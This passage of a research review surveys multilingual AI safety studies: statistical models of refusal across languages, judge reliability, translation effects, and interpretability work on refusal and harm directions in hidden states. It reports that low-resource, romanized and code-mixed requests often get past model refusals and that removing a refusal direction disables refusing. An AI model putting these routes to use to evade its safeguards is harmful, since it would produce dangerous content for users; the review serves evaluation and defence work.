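| $\gamma_L$ | How much harder requests in general are in language $L$ |
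| $\tau_{iL}$ | How much harder this one request is in language $L$ than the other terms predict |
| $\alpha_i$ | Discrimination: how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones |

In English, $\delta$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are zero by definition.

The threatening letter can serve as an example, with invented numbers. Suppose $\alpha = 2$, $\theta = 0.9$ and $\beta = -0.5$. The rows below add the Swahili terms one at a time.

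| Term added | Value in square brackets | Probability of a safe answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (English) | 0.9 − (−0.5) = 1.4 | 94% |
| The model is weaker in Swahili, $\delta = -0.2$ | 1.2 | 92% |
| Swahili is harder in general, $\gamma = 0.1$ | 1.1 | 90% |
| This letter is harder in Swahili, $\tau = 0.6$ | 0.5 | 73% |

Most of the drop comes from this one request, so a developer should check its Swahili wording before paying for thousands of Swahili refusals. But $\tau$ doesn't identify the cause, because a mistranslation, an unfamiliar cultural reference and a judge's repeated error on the same request would all affect it.

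### Why the model needs anchor prompts

The answers alone can't separate $\gamma$ from $\tau$. Adding 0.3 to the general difficulty of Swahili and subtracting 0.3 from each request's own gap leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Examiners who translate a test solve this with anchors, which are questions that are equally hard in both languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) uses anchors for the same purpose in translated tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

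Zhang and colleagues chose 40 anchors from 315 requests. They first excluded requests that models almost always or almost never handled safely, then kept those whose estimated difficulty and discrimination differed least between English and the other languages. The fit holds $\tau$ close to zero for these anchors and pulls the other gaps towards zero unless the data clearly support a large one.

This procedure is somewhat circular, because finding requests without a gap requires a scale that the anchors are supposed to provide. The researchers tested it on simulated data. When half the requests had a gap and every gap made the request harder, 60% of the chosen anchors were wrong, which is worse than choosing at random. With a more realistic mixture of gaps, 3% to 27% were wrong, but the researchers based that mixture on estimates from their own anchors.

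Anchors also can't separate $\gamma$ from $\delta$. If every model is less safe in Swahili by the same amount, Swahili may be a hard language or all the models may be weak in it. The choice between these explanations depends only on the assumptions built into the fit.

The formula also assumes that each request has the same discrimination in every language. Dhar and colleagues tested this assumption on about 100 models and found that discrimination carried over poorly. On a scale where 1 means that the questions rank identically in all languages, mathematics questions scored 0.54 for difficulty and only 0.19 for discrimination. Those were not safety tests, and all the models were fairly small. But Zhang and colleagues also found signs of different discrimination, even in their anchors, in three of nine languages on average. Some of what the formula assigns to $\tau$ may therefore be a difference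 in discrimination.

### What 1.9 million answers showed

The study tested 61 configurations, each pairing one of 16 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek with a sampling setting, which controls how random the model's wording is. Each configuration answered the 315 MultiJail requests ten times in each of ten languages. GPT-5.2 judged the answers.

In low-resource languages, models more often refused a request on some attempts and answered it on others. Testing each request only once is therefore unreliable, because a model that answers a request harmfully one time in ten will usually appear safe on a single attempt.

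Including the request-specific gaps ($\tau$) improves predictions of held-out answers. The full formula scored 0.94, compared with 0.89 without $\tau$, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. For a model family not used to fit the formula, however, it scored 0.83, while a simple table of how often other models refused each request in each language scored 0.86.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that safety is mainly a single quantity, because models that refuse one kind of harmful request tend to refuse the others. This holds for MultiJail, which consists almost entirely of harmful requests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) finds that eight English-language benchmarks require three factors: strictness of refusal, truthfulness and the handling of harm that depends on context. Models that refused more harmful requests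 also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A high $\theta$ on MultiJail may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to refuse requests.

### Twenty-two configurations that were least safe in English

Surprisingly, 22 of the 61 configurations gave more harmful answers in English than in any other language. If the least safe language were random, it would be English in about six configurations. The same pattern appears in the plain harmful response rates, so it doesn't depend on the formula.

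But these 22 are not independent models, because they comprise all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. The Grok configurations are two releases, each run with and without written-out reasoning at four sampling settings. When Zhang and colleagues kept one configuration per model, 6 of 16 models showed the reversal. That is almost the same proportion, but four of the six are presumably the closely related Grok variants. The result is better described as a clear pattern in Grok, with a few examples elsewhere.

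The difference is large in Grok. Its harmful response rate was 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali without reasoning, and 10.0% and 6.8% with reasoning. DeepSeek gave harmful answers only about 3% of the time overall, so how its languages rank matters much less.

Repeating the test on part of XSafety, another multilingual set of requests, again produced 22 reversed configurations, this time out of 53. The matching number is a coincidence, since eight GPT configurations joined the group and eight Grok ones left it. The second test supports the view that English can be the least safe language, but not that this is a stable property of particular models.

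Most of XSafety's English requests are themselves translations, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as written in English. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *All Languages Matter*, took 13 of its 14 categories from a Chinese dataset, used Google Translate, and had professional translators proofread the results twice. This makes it harder to dismiss the reversal by saying that the requests simply work best in their original language. The reversal also seems fairly new, since all four models that Wang and colleagues tested in 2023 were safest in English.

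*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent check, using requests that were machine-translated into African languages and then corrected by people. It sorts answers into harmful, refused and deflected. A deflected answer neither helps nor refuses, often because the model misunderstood the request. The figures for African languages are averages over six languages.

| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, African | Refused, English | Refused, African | Deflected, English | Deflected, African |
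|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 23.1% | 9.0% | 72.1% | 78.7% | 4.8% | 12.3% |
| Grok-4.3 | 17.9% | 11.6% | 78.7% | 78.1% | 3.4% | 10.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9% | 32.6% | 81.0% | 43.4% | 5.0% | 24.0% |
| Average of 16 models | 15.8% | 17.2% | 78.1% | 62.7% | 6.1% | 20.1% |

Both Grok models were again less safe in English, but they weren't much better at refusing in African languages. Additional refusals account for only about half of Grok-4's drop in harmful answers. Grok-4.3 refused no more often in African languages than in English, so its apparent gain in safety consists entirely of deflections.

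### Misunderstanding that looks like safety

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to check Grok's answers for signs that it had failed to understand the request. Such signs appeared in 2.2% of answers in the three low-resource languages, with the highest rate in Javanese (4%). Excluding these answers changed the harmful response rates by less than one percentage point, and the rate in English was still at least 6 points higher.

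The audit probably missed some failures, because its instructions counted an answer as genuine if the model engaged with the content at all. A fluent answer to a misread question could easily pass. Deflection may be so much more common in *TukaBench* because the category is broader there, but the languages and requests also differ.

Misunderstanding is a much larger problem in small models. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, asked models to summarize in English the goal of harmful requests. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters got 99.2% of the goals right for English requests, but only 10% to 48% for requests in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. When the same models received the requests together with a web page to read, their harmful response rate fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in these four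 languages. They did not refuse more often, but unusable answers rose from about 8% to 22%.

The researchers also separated the requests each model understood from those it didn't, leaving out requests about copyright. The rate of harmful answers was roughly the same across languages for understood requests (68% in English and 71% in the other four languages), but for the rest it fell from 64% in English to 54% in the other languages. The lower rate outside English thus reflects poor comprehension. In the commercial models, by contrast, most harmless answers were refusals in every language, so low rates of misunderstanding are plausible in a study of commercial models.

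Some newer tests build this distinction into their grading. *AfriGuard* (2026) doesn't count an incoherent or irrelevant answer as safe just because it contains nothing harmful. The problem can also occur in languages with more text available. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026) suggests that models that process images looked relatively safe in Norwegian because they followed instructions poorly.

### Checks on the judge

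The reversal would also disappear if GPT-5.2 failed to flag enough harmful answers outside English. Grok's gap between English and Bengali would close if GPT-5.2 missed 44% of the harmful Bengali answers and none of the English ones. Errors of this size are possible, since GPT-4 missed about half of the original model's harmful answers in the Aya Red-teaming experiments.

Two of the study's authors compared GPT-5.2's verdicts with their own on 300 answers and agreed with 93% and 97% of them. This is reassuring, but the sample included only 30 answers per language. Native speakers helped with Chinese, Thai and Bengali, while the authors relied on Google Translate for languages such as Swahili and Javanese. Two other model judges mostly agreed with GPT-5.2 on a larger sample, though they agreed least in Javanese. The best evidence is a further check of 300 pairs of answers from the reversed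 configurations. Zhang and colleagues report that the English answers complied in detail, while those in low-resource languages were short refusals.

The judge in *TukaBench*, GPT-4.1, is less reliable. It agreed with the majority of three native speakers on only 65% of answers, ranging from 57% in Amharic to 80% in Swahili. The native speakers rated 20% of a sample of Grok-4's answers in African languages as harmful. That is more than twice the 9.0% the judge found in the full set, and close to the 23.1% it found in English. The sample covered only 50 requests and may have been harder than average, but the independent evidence for the reversal is still weaker than it appears in the table.

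### Does translation quality decide the outcome?

Zhang and colleagues found that translation quality was barely related to the request-specific gaps. Translations that scored better on automatic measures had slightly smaller gaps, with a correlation of about −0.10, so quality accounts for about 1% of the variation. The correlation was practically zero when they used native speakers' ratings in Chinese, Thai and Bengali.

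A few severe mistranslations still had large effects. A request about hotwiring a car became "warm a car" in Bengali, and one about drugging someone's drink became one about secretly drinking it in Chinese. The car request alone accounts for seven of the 15 largest gaps, each in a different language. It also distorts the study's conclusion that gaps are largest for physical harms such as theft. Among the 100 largest gaps, those for theft average 4.0, but without these seven the average would be about 2.1, roughly the same as for discrimination.

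Culture may explain some of the remaining gaps. Native speakers examined 30 perfectly translated requests with very large gaps and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to the FBI or American social security numbers.

Marx and Dunaiski, by contrast, call translation quality the critical factor in whether an attack in a low-resource language succeeds. Their Stellenbosch test found low harmful response rates for translation alone. In multi-turn conversations, they report correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 between translation quality and harmful answers, and they attribute the lower harmful response rates in isiXhosa and isiZulu to poor translation.

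These correlations are limited evidence. The study has only four translated languages and doesn't report how many data points it used. Correlating its published averages for the four languages gives 0.87 to 0.94, so the reported figures may well rest on four points. With four points, unrelated quantities would show a correlation of at least 0.92 in either direction about 8% of the time, and at least 0.87 about 13% of the time. The languages with the worst translations also have the least text online, so the tested models probably understood them less well too.

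The second piece of evidence is that native speakers got harmful answers more often than the automated conversations did. The rate was 12 points higher in isiXhosa and 13 in isiZulu, but it was also 15 points higher in English, which needed no translation. The native speakers could change their approach after each reply, which the automated method couldn't do, and that could explain the whole difference. In Kiswahili, where only one person took part, the rate was 1 point higher.

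Differences in how the teams translated their requests explain part of the conflict. Native speakers translated MultiJail, and in Zhang and colleagues' study, 89% of the rated translations were good or excellent. When nearly all translations are good, quality can't explain much of the variation between them, even if a bad translation does a lot of damage. The 1% therefore applies to carefully translated tests. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) also checked its translations with native speakers and found translation quality an implausible cause of its language gap. Marx and Dunaiski used Google Translate, so quality could matter more in their tests, although they kept only the best translations.

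The studies also differ in what they compare and in the direction of the effect. Zhang and colleagues compare requests within a language, while the Stellenbosch correlations seem to compare whole languages. In MultiJail, bad translations went with more answers that the judge called harmful, perhaps because a softened request no longer triggers a refusal. In the Stellenbosch conversations, bad translations went with fewer such answers, probably because the models lost track of what the user wanted.

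Both effects could be real, and they would partly cancel out in an average. To measure them, researchers would have to give the same models both machine and human translations of the same requests, and record refusals, harmful answers and misunderstandings separately.

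## Experiments on how models represent harm and refusal in different languages

A model that writes a threatening letter in fluent Hausa can evidently follow the request, but it may or may not represent the request as harmful. If it doesn't, it probably needs more Hausa text to link threats in Hausa with what it learned about threats in English, but if it does, a few safety examples may be enough. The letter is the same in either case, so researchers have looked for the difference in the numbers a model computes between receiving a request and answering it.

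### Hidden states and directions

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer represents every word, or piece of a word, as a list of several thousand numbers called its hidden state. In the middle layers, sentences with the same meaning tend to have similar hidden states whatever their language, according to the summary of earlier work in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026).

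To find out how a model represents harm, researchers give it many harmful and harmless requests, average the hidden states of each group at one layer, and subtract:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

The result $r$ is a direction, and a request's score is how far its hidden state lies along $r$. If changing the score changes whether the model refuses, researchers call $r$ a refusal direction. One direction could plausibly cover many kinds of harm, since models that refuse one kind of harmful request tend to refuse the others.

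The table shows an invented model whose hidden states have two numbers instead of thousands. The model refuses a request if the first number is above 2.

| Language | Average harmless request | Average harmful request | Difference | Share of the English difference kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (0, 0) | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | 100% |
| Weak signal | (−1, 3) | (1, 3) | (2, 0) | 50% |
| Different direction | (0, −3) | (0.2, −1) | (0.2, 2) | 5% |
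| No recognition | (0, 6) | (0, 6) | (0, 0) | 0% |

This model refuses the average harmful request only in English. In the language with a weak signal, harmful requests score higher than harmless ones but only reach 1. A cut-off of 0 would separate the two groups, and a few labelled examples are enough to find it. In the language with a different direction, almost all of the difference between the groups is in the second number, which doesn't affect refusal, so the model needs safety examples that link this difference to refusing. In the language with no recognition, safety examples will help little until the model has learned more of the language.

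Real models also seem to represent harm and refusal separately. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that hidden states at the end of a request group by whether the request is harmful, while those just before the answer group by whether the model refuses. The two groupings don't always match. Here, "recognizing harm" means only that the hidden states of harmful and harmless requests differ consistently.

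Such a difference might not affect the answer. Researchers who run an open model themselves can check by strengthening or weakening a direction while the model answers. If the refusal rate changes, the direction plays a part in refusing.

### Do refusals in different languages use the same direction?

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built the PolyRefuse dataset by machine-translating harmful and harmless English requests into 13 languages. Llama 3.1 8B answered 2% of the harmful requests in English, 4% in German, 29% in Korean and 83% in Yoruba. When the researchers computed a refusal direction from English requests and removed it from the models, refusals fell sharply in nearly every language. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai requests had the same effect, and the directions from different languages were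 roughly parallel. Adding a refusal direction brought harmful answers close to zero in most languages, but in Yoruba Gemma 2 9B still answered 28% of harmful requests, down from 58%.

This is strong evidence that refusals in well-covered languages share a mechanism, but it doesn't show that harmful requests in every language trigger it. Disabling a shared mechanism would stop refusals in all languages, but this doesn't tell us whether harmful requests in a particular language trigger the mechanism when it is intact.

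Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to poor separation between harmful and harmless requests outside English. Their evidence is the silhouette score, which is high when each group is compact and far from the other. Llama scored 0.50 in English, 0.22 in German and 0.32 in Yoruba. But it refused far more reliably in German than in Yoruba, so poor separation by this measure can't be the whole explanation.

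Yoruba was also the only clearly low-resource language in the set. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 14B. The model answered 5% of harmful requests in English, 25% in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. When a model refuses so rarely, there are few refusals left to lose, so Ivanova measured the share of existing refusals that disappeared:

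$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $c$ is the share of harmful requests that the model answers. The table applies this formula to Ivanova's results in English and Belarusian.

| Source of the removed direction | English refusals lost | Belarusian refusals lost |
|---|---|---|
| English | 100% | 100% |
| Belarusian | 93% | 94% |
| Tajik | 30% | 63% |
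| Bashkir | 1% | 25% |

Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree, and the table supports this. But Ivanova's claim that the Bashkir and Tajik directions don't reliably affect refusal in any language tested is too strong, because one of them removes 63% of Belarusian refusals. The results within Bashkir and Tajik are less informative, because the model refused only 12% and 8% of requests in those languages to begin with.

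Adding the English direction cut harmful answers to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik, so the shared mechanism can work to some extent in both languages. At the layer Ivanova used, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one, but the two were more similar in later layers. Measuring at one layer can therefore miss a signal that exists elsewhere in the model.

The sample is small, and Belarusian would count as mid-resource in the Aya grouping. Mistranslations may account for some of the answers, because Ivanova is not a native speaker of the three languages tested and checked the machine translations using a knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi. Ivanova is least confident about the Bashkir translations.

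### Recognizing harm without refusing

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), Aziz, Hanif and Koto argue that models often detect harmful requests in low-resource languages but don't refuse them. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. On average, the models refused 88% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 44% in six low-resource ones: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

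The researchers computed one direction from ten high-resource languages and scored requests in all the other languages along it. They measured the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, including some in which the model rarely refused. Harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, as in the weak-signal row of the invented example. The AUC doesn't reflect this drop because it compares requests only within a language and stays the same if every score falls equally.

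However, the harmful requests came from lists made for safety testing and the harmless ones from Alpaca, so the two groups also differ in topic and style. A model could separate them by those differences rather than by harmfulness.

*Minionese* reduces this problem by pairing each of 385 harmful requests with a harmless one that has nearly the same wording. It tests Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B. In the third of its four resource tiers (Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili), a simple classifier trained on the hidden states distinguished harmful from harmless requests with an AUC of at least 0.85, even where the models often failed to refuse. In the lowest tier, which includes Yoruba, Zulu and Guaraní, the hidden states for harmful and harmless requests differed less, and for Yoruba and Zulu the classifier was near chance in the late layers.

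The two papers therefore disagree about Yoruba, where Aziz and colleagues found separation well above chance. The closer match between harmful and harmless requests in *Minionese* may explain the disagreement. If so, safety examples could be enough for Swahili, while Yoruba and Zulu would also need more ordinary text.

Evidence from a larger model further supports the idea that recognizing harm and refusing are separate. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) used matched pairs of requests to study Sarvam-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model built for English and Indian languages. The harm directions for English and five Indian languages were nearly parallel, with a cosine of about 0.9 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). But the change in hidden states that accompanied a refusal was almost at right angles to these harm directions.

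Sarvam-30B sends each word through a few of its many specialized subnetworks. In the middle layers, English and the Indian languages shared many of the subnetworks most associated with harm, but by the last layer they shared almost none. Kompella and Mahajan suggest this is why refusal can fail in one language but not others. When they strengthened the harm direction throughout the answer, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered in the Indian languages, but only 4% of harmless requests.

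*Who Bridges Safety?* looks for connections between a model's individual units that English shares with nine other languages. Switching these off in Qwen3-8B raised the average harmful response rate from 33% to 92%, while switching off the same number of random connections made no difference. The researchers then trained fewer than 1% of the parameters of Gemma 2 9B, chosen for their part in such connections. On MultiJail, the harmful response rate across English, Chinese, Korean, Bengali and Swahili fell from 12.3% to 2.3%, compared with 11.5% after ordinary DPO, which suggests that the choice of parameters to train matters. The method isn't especially data-efficient, since finding the connections took 802 harmful requests with refusals per language.

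### Sixty-four examples in the target language

Aziz and colleagues used their finding to repair refusal without retraining the model. A small classifier uses the model's hidden state to classify each request as harmful or harmless. The program strengthens the harm direction for requests classified as harmful and removes it for the rest, so that the model doesn't refuse needlessly. They trained the classifier on 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests in each of ten high-resource languages, 4,000 in total. Calibration then adds 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests in the target language.

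The table shows the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones, in percentage points, averaged over the six low-resource languages. A model that refused every request would therefore score zero.

| Model | Original | High-resource examples only | With 64 target-language examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

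The 64 examples made a large difference only for Llama. For Qwen and Gemma, most of the gain came from data in other languages. Averaged over the three models, refusals of harmful requests rose from 44% to 67%, and refusals of harmless ones from 10% to 13%.

The models still didn't refuse a third of the harmful requests, for reasons that varied by model. In 94% of Gemma's remaining failures, the classifier hadn't flagged the request, so better calibration might help. In 68% of Qwen's, the classifier had flagged the request and the program had strengthened the direction, but the model still didn't refuse. The worst case was Amharic, where the classifier flagged 84% of harmful requests but Qwen refused only 32%, up from 4%. Perhaps Qwen writes Amharic too poorly to produce a refusal. The judge sorted answers only into refusals and non-refusals, so some of the failures may be confused text rather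 than harmful help. The judge also tended to overcount refusals.

The calibration and test requests were all machine-translated, but a further test used IndoSafety, a benchmark of locally written and edited requests in formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. Refusals rose from 6% to 68% in Qwen and from 15% to 89% in Gemma. These gains are encouraging for local harm, though strengthening the direction for every request produced slightly more refusals. The test also had no harmless requests, so it could not measure how often the models would wrongly refuse them.

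The experiment shows that 64 examples can be enough to adjust a cut-off inside a model, but not that training on 64 refusals would work as well. The method requires access to hidden states, so a company that reaches its model only through a provider's interface can't use it. Such a company may still have to rely on the provider to fully retrain the model on multilingual refusals of the kind that Krasnodębska and colleagues tested.

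### How much of the English signal is left?

The most pessimistic result comes from Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful English requests into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, then rewrote them to sound natural in their own culture. For each language $L$, the researchers measured how much of the English direction remained:

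$$\text{retained signal} = \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_L}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}} \times 100\%$$

This is the formula behind the last column of the invented example. For the corrected translations, the results were:

| Language | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
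| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

Only Swahili in Llama retained more than 10% of the signal. The culturally adapted requests gave similar figures. The directions that Kompella and Mahajan report for Indian languages imply that a model trained for those languages retained roughly 53% to 60%.

A low percentage doesn't by itself contradict the finding that harm remains separable. In the different-direction row of the invented example, only 5% of the signal is left, but harmful and harmless requests are still easy to tell apart. A negative percentage is harder to reconcile with the results of Aziz and colleagues, because it means that harmful requests score lower on average than harmless ones along the English direction. They tested the same Llama and Qwen models in Amharic and Swahili and found that harmful requests usually scored higher along a direction that included English, so the two results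 are unlikely to both be true of the same requests.

The harmless requests are the most likely reason. Aziz and colleagues translated one set into every language. Oppong and colleagues took theirs from a safety dataset for English, the Aya Dataset for Hausa and Swahili, and a collection of translated sentences for Twi. In Twi, comparing harmful with harmless text therefore also means comparing questions with ordinary sentences, which could hide a shared harm signal or distort its size.

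The choice of requests and layers may matter too. Wang and colleagues computed directions only from harmful requests that a model tended to refuse, which excluded the failures that Oppong and colleagues wanted to explain. Oppong and colleagues measured every model at layer 16, whereas Aziz and colleagues found that refusal in Llama depended most on layer 10. Still, the near-right angle between the Bashkir and English directions appeared in a dataset with matching harmless requests, so the loss of signal in some languages is probably real.

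Oppong and colleagues also argue that models understand the requests, because the directions for literal and culturally adapted versions were almost identical, with cosines of 0.95 to 0.996. This is weak evidence because they subtracted the same average for harmless requests from both versions, so anything unusual about that average makes the two directions look alike.

Their measure of behaviour, the probability that an answer begins with one of a few standard refusal phrases, has a similar weakness. It averaged about 1% over all languages and 0.2% in Swahili, whereas Aziz and colleagues found that Qwen refused 23% of harmful Swahili requests and Llama 39%. The two studies used different requests, but a gap this large suggests that models often use other phrases to refuse. The paper's claim that the models fail to begin a refusal in over 98.8% of cases therefore shouldn't be taken to mean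 that they refuse less than 1.2% of the time.

### Romanized and mixed-language requests

Many people type Hindi or Bengali in Latin letters, or switch between languages within a sentence. *Minionese* tests whether writing this way changes how models respond. The table shows the share of harmful requests that two models did not refuse. Repeated translation means translating a request into the target language, back into English, and into the target language again, which adds the unnatural phrasing typical of translated text.

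| Form of the request | Korean, Aya Expanse 8B | Hindi, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 14% | 15% |
| Repeated translation | 51% | 48% |
| Latin letters | 98% | 99% |

The language is the same in every row, so its resource tier can't explain the differences. A plausible reason is that models were trained on little Korean in Latin letters. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* cites a finding that the same text activates largely different features in a model when it is written in Latin letters instead of the language's usual script. *Minionese* attributes the failures to the harm signal being lost before it can affect refusal, but its hidden-state measurements mainly cover ordinary translations.

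Some of these answers may be confused rather than harmful, since the judge counted everything except a refusal as a failure. Some results for languages already written in Latin letters also look like errors. Qwen failed to refuse 75% of the translated Yoruba requests but refused all of the supposedly romanized ones, although romanizing Yoruba should change little beyond its accents and tone marks.

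Requests that mix English with another language worked moderately well or better in every tier. When the other language was Yoruba, the failure rate was 62% for Aya Expanse and 82% for Llama. *Minionese* suggests that mixing disrupts how a model identifies the language. If that is right, more Yoruba-only text may not solve the problem, and safety data should include mixed requests.

*BanglaShield* (2026) contains about 2,000 prompts, each written in Bengali script, in Latin letters and in a version mixed with English, Hindi or Urdu words. All three versions have the same label, so a developer can attribute a change in a model's behaviour to the written form. However, a program made the substitutions, and they don't follow the grammatical patterns of people who mix languages naturally.

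### From small open models to commercial systems

Most of these experiments used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and many used the same ones. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B appear in studies by Wang, Aziz and Oppong and their colleagues and in *Minionese*, so agreement among these studies may partly reflect properties of those two models. Sarvam-30B is larger, but it was the only model Kompella and Mahajan examined in depth. They also partially checked Qwen3-30B-A3B, which answered 28% of harmful requests in Indian languages and 7% in English. Its late layers had a structure similar to Sarvam-30B's, but strengthening the parts that produce refusals worked less well.

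Outsiders can't inspect the hidden states of the largest commercial models, and their behaviour gives only indirect clues. In the *TukaBench* results, for example, Grok-4.3 refused harmful requests about as often in African languages as in English, while Claude Haiku 4.5 refused them far less often in African languages. A weak signal, a failure to recognise harm, or poor comprehension could each explain Claude's lower rate. Sarvam-30B writes out its reasoning, mostly in English, before it answers in an Indian language, and Kompella and Mahajan caution that their account may not hold for models that answer directly.
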